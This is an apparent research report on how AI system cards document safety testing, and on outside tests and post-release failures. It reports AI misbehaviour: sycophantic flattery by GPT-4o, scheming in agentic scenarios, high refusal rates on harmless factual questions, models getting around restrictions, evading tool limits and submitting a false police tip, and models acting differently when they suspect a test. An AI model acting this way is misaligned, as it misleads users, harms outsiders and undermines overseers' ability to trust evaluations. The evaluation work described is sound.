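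The best survey for tools is the 2025 AI Agent Index. Staufer and colleagues recorded 45 pieces of information, eight of them on safety and evaluation, about each of 30 agents. Of the 240 safety and evaluation entries, 135 (56%) were empty. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results. Only four agents had system cards of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

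These counts leave out tests of the underlying model. Most of the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini, so their developers may have relied on the model's card. The card is a weak substitute for testing the agent, because an agent's behavior also depends on its tools, memory and permissions, and adding these to a model creates new ways for it to fail.

Capability benchmarks had been published for nine of the 30 agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), found the same imbalance, with plenty of information about what agents could do and little about safety. The second edition covers fewer agents and uses different criteria, so comparing the two can't show whether reporting improved during the year.

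### Turns and long inputs

Turns and input length appear in the surveys only in passing. In the Future of Life Institute's November tables, "multi-turn" appears once, as an example of how Google DeepMind prompted its model in dangerous-capability tests. Input length also appears once, for Anthropic, which varied prompt length in its tests of AI research. The institute checked neither as a separate item for every company.

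In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) searched the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, for safety keywords. About 75% had some safety information. The researchers complained that safety sections often contained general disclaimers without describing the conditions under which safeguards weaken, such as escalation over several turns. But their keywords covered risks, not test conditions, so they didn't count how many developers reported multi-turn tests.

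Ulurmak and Kurban did examine a related condition, the number of attempts an attacker gets. They found public single-attempt results for seven of their ten models, but 100-attempt results for only two. Attempts differ from turns because an attacker can start a new conversation for each attempt. But more attempts, like more turns, give a model more chances to fail, and the easier condition was also better documented here.

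The table gives the conditions for which each survey had an explicit item or count.

| Survey | Sample | Conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues | 3 model reports | Tools, as part of elicitation |
| Future of Life Institute, November 2025 | 8 companies | Tools, in capability tests |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 50 models | None |
| Reuel and colleagues | 5,816 models | Tools, through settings for agentic tests |
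| Uppadhyay and colleagues | 23 model releases | Languages |
| *RedVox* | 38 speech models | Languages |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | Tools |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 downloadable models | None |

### Whether longer cards report more conditions

No study seems to have compared the length of system cards with the test conditions they report. A rough check of a few cards, based on the surveys, suggests that the extra pages in longer cards mostly cover more topics and more tests of each risk.

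The o3 card is roughly a quarter as long as the Claude 4 card. The best-documented test in the o3 card at least partially met 11 of the 20 applicable STREAM criteria, and the best-documented test in the Claude 4 card met 11 of 23. The small gap between these scores means little because the tests were different, but the longer card didn't document any one test much more fully.

Greater length also added few risk areas in the Future of Life Institute's table. The card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered all four areas, and the shorter card for Grok 4 covered three. The institute cited pages as late as 148 in the Claude card and none after page 6 in the Grok card. According to Mamirov and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documentation also includes interpretability studies, investigations of reward hacking (models exploiting flaws in how they are scored) and assessments of the model's own welfare.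 These additions are useful, but they are topics rather than test conditions.

The range of test conditions a card reports isn't closely related to its length either. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is longer than its card for Claude 4 and adds a multi-turn failure rate, but its main refusal test no longer covers languages other than English. OpenAI's much shorter GPT-5 card covers multiple languages, multi-turn conversations and tool use, and even the brief Grok 4 card covers tool use.

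A very short card limits what a developer can explain, and the three companies with entries in the institute's November elicitation table all published fairly detailed cards. In a longer card, readers would learn more about test conditions from one sentence giving the languages, maximum number of turns, input length and available tools than from another chapter on a new risk.

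## What outside tests of the same models found under other conditions

A survey of system cards can show that a developer published no result for a condition, but only a test can show whether the condition makes any difference. The most informative outside tests send a model the same requests under two conditions, such as in English and in Swahili, and change nothing else. Ideally, they also use the version of the model that the card describes.

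Even a well-controlled test can show only that a failure existed, not that the developer knew about it. An outside result is better evidence of what the developer knew when it released its next model. In October 2023, researchers reported that GPT-4's safeguards were much weaker in some languages. OpenAI had published its own warning in the GPT-4 card seven months earlier, so it had both the warning and the researchers' findings available when it released GPT-4o in 2024.

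### The same prompts in ten languages

In early 2025, government bodies from eight countries and the European Union, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts for the exercise. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to jailbreaks, which in practice meant prompt injection.

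The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both downloadable. Human reviewers judged 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's, but the institutes did not disclose which model got which score. In every language, the results were within about 10–15% of those in English. The table gives more detailed comparisons and shows how often an automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers.

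| Language | Result compared with English | Judge disagreed with reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Prompt injection succeeded 63.7% of the time against one model (26.3% in English) and 33% against the other (23%) | 18.9% |
| Telugu | Inconsistent, with many replies in English | 15.0% |
| Farsi | 21 cases in which only the English response was acceptable | 8.9% |
| French | About 1 point apart on average, but 8–10 points worse on prompt injection | 8.3% |
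| Korean | 98 prompt injections succeeded only in Korean, 29 only in English | 6.7% |
| Cantonese | No clear difference (prompt injection not tested) | 5% or less |

The Korean comparison is the most direct because it uses the same attacks in both languages. Of the attacks that worked in only one language, more than three times as many worked in Korean as in English. Averaging the French results across types of harm also hid a weakness. Both models did worse in French than in English on prompt injection, but better results on one set of privacy questions offset this.

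On privacy, both models did worse in English than in some other languages. The gap between English and the best language was about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

These results are limited because the institutes mostly relied on a single run in each language and had few reviewers, and one of the two models officially supported only English. For the prompt injection tests, the institutes put the system's instructions and the user's text in one message. Developers normally keep these separate, so the attacks may have succeeded more often than they would in real products.

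The models also often replied in a different language from the prompt. One replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts and 35% of the Farsi ones. A test in Telugu may therefore measure how a model handles Telugu requests but show little about the safety of its Telugu replies.

None of the GPT, Claude or Gemini cards discussed earlier covers either model, so the exercise isn't evidence of what those cards left out. It does show that language can make a modest difference overall and a large one for a particular kind of attack.

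### What an automated judge can miss

Developers grade large refusal tests automatically, so grading errors can affect the rates they publish. In the joint test, Japanese reviewers and the automated judge both assessed the responses to 400 prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| Model | Acceptable according to the judge | Acceptable according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 89.8% | 79.8% |
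| Model 2 | 97.3% | 92.5% |

The judge missed 40 of the 81 Model 1 responses that the reviewers found unacceptable, and 19 of 30 for Model 2. It never rejected a response that the reviewers accepted, so all its errors made the models look safer. Across the languages, its most common error was accepting responses that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

The true disagreement may have been larger, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts while making their own. The institutes chose this judge partly for its cost, and a developer might use a better one. But a developer whose grader made similar mistakes could unknowingly publish a Japanese harmless response rate five or ten points too high.

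A model that doesn't understand a request can also appear safe. Vij and colleagues report that some Telugu responses were so hard to read that reviewers could mark them as safe, even though the model had not refused. This apparent safety may disappear as a model gets better at the language.

### Models that failed more often in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested commercial models on a larger scale. They gave 16 models the same 315 prompts in ten languages, ten times each. They also varied the settings that control how random the replies are, which produced 61 configurations and 1.9 million responses. GPT-5.2 graded the responses. On a sample of 300, it agreed with one human evaluator 93% of the time and with another 97% of the time.

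| Models | Harmful response rate | Configurations that failed most in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and nano | 4.2–6.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 2.0, 2.5 and 3 Flash versions | 3.5–11.8% | 0 of 24 |
| Grok 4 and 4.1 versions | 5.3–28.1% | 16 of 16 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 2.9–3.0% | 4 of 4 |

The GPT models mostly followed the expected pattern, with the highest failure rates often in Swahili or Javanese. Grok showed the opposite pattern, giving harmful responses to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. With reasoning off, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Zhang and colleagues checked whether poor comprehension of the other languages explained this, but found signs of it in only 2.2% of cases.

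If language made no difference, English would be worst about one time in ten. It was worst in 22 of the 61 configurations, but configurations of the same model behave much alike. When each model is counted once, English was worst for 6 of 16, and four of those were versions of Grok. The reversal is therefore well supported for Grok but much less so for models in general.

The results also depended on the choice of prompts. On a second dataset, English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight of the Grok configurations no longer showed the pattern and eight GPT configurations now did. A developer that tested languages with only one set of prompts could easily misidentify the weakest language.

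An English-only refusal test in a system card can overstate or understate a model's safety in other languages. Such a test would have made the GPT models look safer than they often were in Swahili, and Grok look less safe than it was in Bengali.

To separate the causes of failure, Zhang and colleagues borrowed a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each prompt as an exam question. They modeled the chance of a safe response as

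P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other symbols are:

- θ: the model's overall robustness
- δ: an adjustment for that model in a particular language
- β: how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English
- γ: the general difficulty of the language
- τ: any extra difficulty of that prompt in that language
- α: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

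In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so if α is 1, θ is 3 and β is 0, the model has a 95% chance of responding safely. If another language adds 0.5 to the difficulty and the particular prompt adds another 1.5, the chance falls to 73%. The harmless response rate for that language would include the drop, but readers couldn't tell from it that most of the drop came from this prompt and not from the language as a whole.

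Even after allowing for each language's general effect, 44% of the prompts outside a reference set were harder in Javanese than in English, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. The most affected prompts tended to involve concrete subjects such as theft and weapons.

Poor translation explained only about 1% of this variation, but it caused some of the most extreme results. In one prompt, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Native speakers found notable problems in 11% of the 945 translations they checked. The original prompts had flaws too. An automated check rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, so it would be a mistake to count a helpful answer to one of those 45 as a safety failure.

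Most of these models were smaller or cheaper versions of the models with the best-known system cards. The clearest match is Claude 3 Haiku, which is covered by the Claude 3 card. That card doesn't report refusal rates by language. Zhang and colleagues found that the Claude models were generally safer in English, but they published this more than two years after Claude 3 came out. GPT-4.1 mini and nano have no system card to compare with the outside results.

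### Whether a refusal learned in English carries over

Researchers have since tested OpenAI's early hope that safeguards built in English would carry over to other languages, mostly by looking inside models.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives refusal rates for harmful requests in 23 languages. Models refused 87.9% of these requests in languages with plenty of text available, 78.9% in a middle group and 43.9% in languages with little. This drop is far larger than any in Zhang and colleagues' results, probably because the two studies used different models and prompts. The 23-language study included Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download.

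The researchers then checked whether a model's internal activity differed between harmful and harmless requests. In most of the languages, a simple classifier ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In some languages, the classifier did well but the models refused few harmful requests. Their internal activity apparently reflected that a request was harmful, but they answered it anyway.

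*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports similar evidence for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In most combinations of model and language, harmful prompts produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal they produced in English. The researchers used both literal translations and versions adapted to local culture, and the models represented the two as very similar in meaning. This suggests that the models understood the requests but did not connect them to refusing.

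GPT-4o answered far more exam questions correctly than GPT-4 in languages including Hausa and Amharic. If GPT-4o worked like the models in these studies, its better understanding of Hausa would not necessarily have made it better at refusing harmful requests in that language. The studies don't show that it worked that way, because outsiders can't inspect its internal activity.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the research, reports that studies repeatedly find weaker safeguards in low-resource languages, and that most attribute them to uneven training data. The Frontier Model Forum says the weakness could lie in the model, in the filters around it, or in both. Studies of a model's internal signals can't detect problems in the filters, so developers would need to test the finished product as well.

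### Agents in nine languages

The government institutes later tested agents too, in their third joint exercise after ones in November 2024 and February 2025, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The exercise tested language and tool use together, two conditions that developers had mostly reported separately.

In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe 156 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes ran the tasks in English and eight other languages. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, an honest user's file or web page contained a hostile instruction. The rest were honest requests that were vague or risky, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. All the tools were simulated.

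Human reviewers marked each attempt as a pass or a fail.

| | Model A (larger, closed) | Model B (smaller, downloadable) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Lowest and highest language | 33% and 57% | 14% and 35% |

An agent could fail without doing harm, either by refusing an honest request or because it couldn't use the tools. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of the honest tasks. The pass rates therefore combine safety with competence, and aren't comparable with the refusal rates in developers' cards.

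The pass rates were much lower than the acceptability rates in the earlier chat exercise, but Seah and colleagues warned that the models and tasks differed. The institutes gave the agents few safeguards, whereas a product such as Operator asks for confirmation and has a separate monitor.

English results were slightly better overall, but only because of Model A, and there was no consistent pattern by language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the exercise could easily have missed a moderate difference between two languages. Translating the tools also caused errors, for example when someone changed a name in the task but not in the tool.

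Automated judges did worse here than in the chat exercise. One disagreed with the reviewers on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. When an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question, reviewers failed it for starting, but a judge might pass it for not finishing. Developers who grade agents automatically need to decide how to count such cases, because this could change the published rate considerably.

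In a few English runs, the agents seemed to notice that they were in a simulation (at least twice for Model A and five times for Model B). Some carried out the harmful task while warning against doing it in the real world. An agent that treats a test as pretend may behave differently for a real user, so the pass rates could be too low or too high.

The institutes did not name the two models, so outsiders can't match the results to a card.

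### The same task in one message or several

The clearest comparison of single-turn and multi-turn behavior concerns capability. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on the same tasks with the instructions either given in a single message or revealed by a simulated user over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn version, mostly because the models became less consistent.

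The result shows that the number of turns can matter a lot even when the content of the request stays the same, and that single-turn scores can overstate how well a model performs in conversation. The tasks were ordinary ones such as writing code, so the result doesn't show whether refusals weaken over more turns.

Some evidence on safeguards comes from the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 would keep following a deployer's standing instructions when a user pressed them over several turns to violate those instructions. Both did slightly better than o3. Their failures often came after the user had repeated a demand, and Claude Sonnet 4 failed somewhat more often than Claude Opus 4.

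The comparison favored Claude because OpenAI's testers had developed the conversations against OpenAI's own models, then replayed the user's messages word for word to the other models. A real user would have adapted to Claude's replies. The test also had no single-turn version, so it can't isolate the effect of a longer conversation.

Some of the failures were sensible decisions. In one conversation, the instructions were to speak only in poems, but the user's friend seemed to be having a severe allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave direct advice, which the test counted as a failure.

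### What OpenAI found in Claude 4

OpenAI tested the two Claude models through Anthropic's public interface, so the models match those in the Claude 4 card. However, both companies relaxed some safeguards outside their models for the exercise. The results therefore reflect the models more than the products people used.

Anthropic's card reported that extended thinking helped the models respond safely to harmful requests, but OpenAI's results were more mixed. In one test, the model had to act as a math tutor and guide students without giving them the answer, while users tried to talk it into doing so. Claude Sonnet 4 without thinking did far better than Claude Opus 4 with it. OpenAI also ran 13 agentic scenarios 100 times each, and Claude Opus 4 schemed more often with thinking than without it. Anthropic's finding may well hold for blatantly harmful requests, but it doesn't seem to extend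 to every kind of pressure.

OpenAI also found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, which it ran without web access. On music and entertainment, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 81% and Claude Opus 4 declined 62%. Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 card that both models refused fewer than 1% of harmless prompts. The figures are compatible because Anthropic used harmless prompts on sensitive topics, while OpenAI asked obscure factual questions that the models were often unsure about. But a reader of the card alone could easily have assumed that the models almost never declined a harmless question.

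In a third test, OpenAI put each of 60 forbidden questions in about 20 different forms, including translations. The Claude models largely withstood the translations and the kind of long prompt that Anthropic had studied in April 2024, though OpenAI did not give the length of its prompts. OpenAI thought that in some low-resource languages, such as Guarani, the models had resisted only because they did not understand the request. If Anthropic's own refusal test included such languages, the same lack of understanding could have raised its rate for "multiple languages".

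The Claude models initially scored a little below o3 and o4-mini on this test. After reading many of the responses, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap came from its automated grader, which sometimes marked a polite redirection as a failure. The judge in the Japanese test made the opposite error and was too lenient. In both cases, people found the problem only by reading the responses.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

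Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in simulated scenarios involving misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models, and o3 behaved best. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, and sometimes gave detailed instructions for making drugs.

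Some of these models match a published card better than others. The joint card for o3 and o4-mini was only a few months old, but OpenAI had updated GPT-4o since publishing its card. GPT-4.1 had no card, and Anthropic supplied a kind of evidence about it that OpenAI had not published in any form at launch.

Sycophancy is the clearest gap. OpenAI wrote that it released its first public sycophancy tests with GPT-5, in August 2025, so its cards for the four models Anthropic tested could not have included these results. OpenAI did say that reducing sycophancy was already a major effort.

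In its response, OpenAI said it had found "similar results" internally, referring to the strong performance of reasoning models such as o3. About the weaknesses, it said that Anthropic's findings "generally align with our own active research priorities". That shows OpenAI was working on these problems by late August 2025, but not whether it had measured them before it released the models.

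## Failures after release and the developers' explanations

When a model fails in public, its developer sometimes explains what it tested before release. These explanations can include details that system cards omit and outside testers can't see, such as who had doubts before the launch and why the company went ahead. OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation in May 2025, after it withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

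### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update in ChatGPT on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see a problem with the model's behavior. GPT-4o was praising users excessively, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. In one case reported by Bloomberg and retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

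OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on April 29. The company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised more evaluations and more chances for users to try models before launch, but it didn't describe the tests it had run on this update. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, called this account "relatively thin" and compared the second one, from May 2, to a good postmortem of a service outage.

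The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks the company ran on new versions of ChatGPT's model at the time. One was an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with those of other users.

| Check before launch | What it covered | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat, personality | Generally good |
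| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Not given |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to use | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy evaluation | None in the launch process | – |

By the definitions given earlier, OpenAI missed only part of this failure, although it used the word "missed" in the title. It seems OpenAI did not foresee how several changes would combine. Each looked beneficial by itself, and one rewarded the model during training for replies that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

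OpenAI knew about sycophancy as a type of failure. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. OpenAI had said almost nine months earlier, in the GPT-4o card, that it intended to study emotional reliance further, and its researchers were studying this and other related problems. None of that work had become part of the launch process, so OpenAI had deprioritized sycophancy.

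OpenAI did notice the expert testers' doubts, but overruled them. Although a few testers felt that something was off, the test results were good, and OpenAI launched because users in the A/B test had responded well. It later called this "the wrong call". However, the doubts were quite vague. The testers hadn't explicitly warned about sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

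The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this failure. OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of rating to judge whether the new version was better. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them, the test would reward the behavior that training had exaggerated. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favor agreeable replies and that its A/B tests lacked the right signals.

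Sycophancy is a risk, not a test condition, so OpenAI could have caught some of it with single-turn prompts, such as the request for affirmations about hunger. Other parts of the failure, such as reinforcing someone's anger over many days, would probably appear only in long conversations or across several. OpenAI said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats had worsened the effects in some cases, although it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

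After the rollback, OpenAI started adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to blocking launches over issues such as hallucination, deception or personality problems, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception evaluations more to track progress than to stop a release. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which interested users would try some models early, and it promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

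That last promise addressed a gap in the system cards. OpenAI writes cards for big launches, and it didn't proactively announce this update because it expected the changes to be subtle. Anyone looking for safety information in April 2025 would have found the August 2024 card, which described an earlier version of the model.

OpenAI disclosed the internal discussions, the missing evaluation and the testers' doubts three days after its April 29 account. A reader of the first account alone might have concluded that the company hadn't known about the problem. Developers rarely publish a second account of a failure, so some failures may look missed only because the developer published just one.

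### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On August 26, 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, prompted by what it called "heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. Courts are now hearing lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health.

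OpenAI described a second weakness in the same post. Separate classifiers are supposed to block the model's harmful replies, but they sometimes rated content as less serious than it was and let it through. The two weaknesses could compound each other, since the classifiers matter most when the model's own training has stopped working. OpenAI didn't say whether this had happened.

Unlike the May account, the August post doesn't list pre-release tests. The May account mentions that OpenAI tested its models' answers to questions about suicide. Like the company's long-standing refusal test, this testing probably consisted mostly of short exchanges, where OpenAI's safeguards work best.

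It is harder to establish when OpenAI found out. The company wrote that it had learned about the problem "over time" but gave no date. The table lists some of its earlier statements about long-term or prolonged use.

| Date | Publication | What OpenAI acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o system card | Some testers seemed attached to the model, and longer-term effects needed study |
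| April 29, 2025 | First account of the flattery | It had not fully accounted for how interactions change over time |
| May 2, 2025 | Second account | Sycophancy raised concerns about emotional over-reliance and mental health |
| Early August 2025 | Announcement of break reminders | Spending less time in ChatGPT is often a good sign |
| August 26, 2025 | Statement on people in crisis | Safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations |

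The first four statements are about how ChatGPT affects its users, and only the last is about safeguards weakening. A company could worry about users becoming attached to a model without knowing that the model refuses less reliably after a hundred messages. The first four statements alone therefore don't prove that OpenAI knew about this kind of failure.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI knew of the weakness slightly earlier. It introduced the break reminders after months of reports about delusions and dependency following prolonged use, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT*. It had introduced a multi-turn refusal test in July, and Anthropic had acknowledged a similar weakness in its own models in May. Since OpenAI's August 26 statement said it had learned of the weakness "over time", it almost certainly knew before it released GPT-5 earlier that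 month. The dates don't show whether it knew before it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

The first changes were mostly to the product. A week after the statement, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan that included sending sensitive conversations to reasoning models and adding parental controls. In October, OpenAI published test results, estimating that its updated model fell short of the company's guidelines 65–80% less often across several areas of mental health. In August, it had claimed that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by more than 25% in mental health emergencies.

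The Decoder reports that the update raised the share of acceptable answers from 77% to 91% in conversations about suicide and from 50% to 97% in those about emotional dependency. The earlier 50% failure rate on emotional dependency is large for a problem OpenAI had written about in 2024, and the company was able to measure it within about two months of the August statement.

OpenAI defined acceptable answers and ran the automated tests itself, although outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 responses. They judged that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI reported a larger reduction of 65–80%, but the two figures may not use the same baseline.

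In an undated update, OpenAI described new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May 2026, it announced changes to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026).

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken a number of unintended actions on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

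- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using URL shorteners to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages

Most of the examples that outlets retold involve models from 2026, but one involves Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, fast model that Anthropic released in October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had the model make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out, as part of an automated internal task. One page was about an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. On July 18, 2026, the model used the form to report having seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect. It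 left the name and contact fields empty.

The tip went to the spam folder and never reached an investigator. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days later, and notified the police in early October. The police department called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid submitting forms. The failure occurred when the model carried out a loosely worded task from Anthropic on a page where it could do harm. It involved no malicious user or hostile web page.

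Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) reports several tests of the model with tools, but under quite different conditions.

| | Prompt injection tests | Behavioral audit | July 2026 task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Virtual machine, simulated email and chat servers, command line | Situations and tool results simulated by another model | Live web pages |
| Source of the danger | Hostile instructions in files, messages or websites | Misuse, or the model's own initiative | Gaps in honest instructions |
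| Effect on outsiders | None | None | A false report to the police |

The card's chapter on agentic safety focuses on malicious use and prompt injection. With safeguards on, Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted 92.4% of the injection attacks in the computer-use test. It also refused 99% of a set of malicious coding requests after Anthropic changed the model's instructions. These are good results, but they have almost no bearing on the police tip. The chapter has no equivalent of the test in which OpenAI gave Operator 100 ordinary tasks and counted its harmful mistakes.

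The behavioral audit came closer. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, put Claude Haiku 4.5 in a wide range of simulated situations, and graded 830 transcripts for 18 kinds of behavior. One was "unexpected initiative", defined as high-impact actions nobody had asked for. But a grader might not have counted something like the police tip, because Anthropic had asked the model to perform tasks on the page. Anthropic also averaged each score over all the scenarios, including irrelevant ones, and cautioned that the absolute numbers were not very informative.

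Anthropic said its assessment of Claude Haiku 4.5 was "somewhat lighter-weight" than usual because the model was built for speed and low cost and did not advance the frontier of capability. OpenAI had made a similar argument about GPT-4.1. The argument makes sense for risks that depend on great skill, such as helping to design a biological weapon. It is weaker for everyday mistakes with tools, because almost any current model can use tools for simple tasks such as filling in a web form. In the same card, Anthropic recommended the model for agentic work, including running many copies in parallel, so even rare mistakes could add up.

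The card also warns about how far to trust the results. In about 9% of the audit transcripts, the model openly speculated that it was being tested. Anthropic explained in the card that it withheld the full results of another set of tests, on blackmail and other extreme behavior, because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in a real situation. At launch, though, Anthropic cited the audit in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* when it called the model "our safest model yet", with the qualification "by this metric".

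In the case of the police tip, the model may have made the opposite mistake and treated a real page as an exercise. Anthropic said the model appeared to be producing example content for the task and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If that is right, an honesty test might have missed the problem, and it would have been more useful to test whether the model could tell a practice form from a real one.

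When Anthropic introduced computer use in October 2024, it advised customers to have a person supervise sensitive tasks. In its own project in 2026, a model was using live websites with so little supervision that a false police report went unnoticed for more than two months. Anthropic had recognized the general risk, though it may not have foreseen this particular outcome.

Anthropic responded mainly with containment and monitoring. It turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It also built tools that, in its tests, blocked every case in the report, and it began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems. It acknowledged that alignment training alone was not yet enough.

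These steps protect outsiders, but they make evaluations less realistic. The model submitted the tip on a live page, and Anthropic can no longer observe its models on live pages in internal evaluations. Offline copies of websites could make up for some of this loss if the models respond to a copy as they would to the real site.

### What developers can learn only from use

Developers argue that no set of tests before release can find every failure. OpenAI wrote in its second account of the flattery that its evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use helps it notice subtle problems, such as changes in tone.

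Scale is a good reason to accept part of this argument. If a model fails badly in one out of 100,000 conversations, a developer that tests 10,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. If each had one conversation a week, the failure would occur about 5,000 times a week.

People also find new uses for a model after its release, and a developer can't easily write realistic tests for a use that barely exists yet. OpenAI said that people had begun relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus. But OpenAI had some warning from its 2024 testing of GPT-4o.

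A third problem is that models may behave differently in tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations from real use at OpenAI. In both settings, agents ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models behaved less safely in the evaluations than in real use.

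Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation changed the rate substantially, and a correct purpose and an incorrect one moved it in opposite directions. OpenAI has started tracking the gap between evaluations and real use, so it can check whether its tests are realistic.

Anthropic's more recent models seem to be more aware of tests than Claude Haiku 4.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. That figure isn't comparable with the 9% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which counted only suspicions the model put into words. Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gave little indication of how this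 awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

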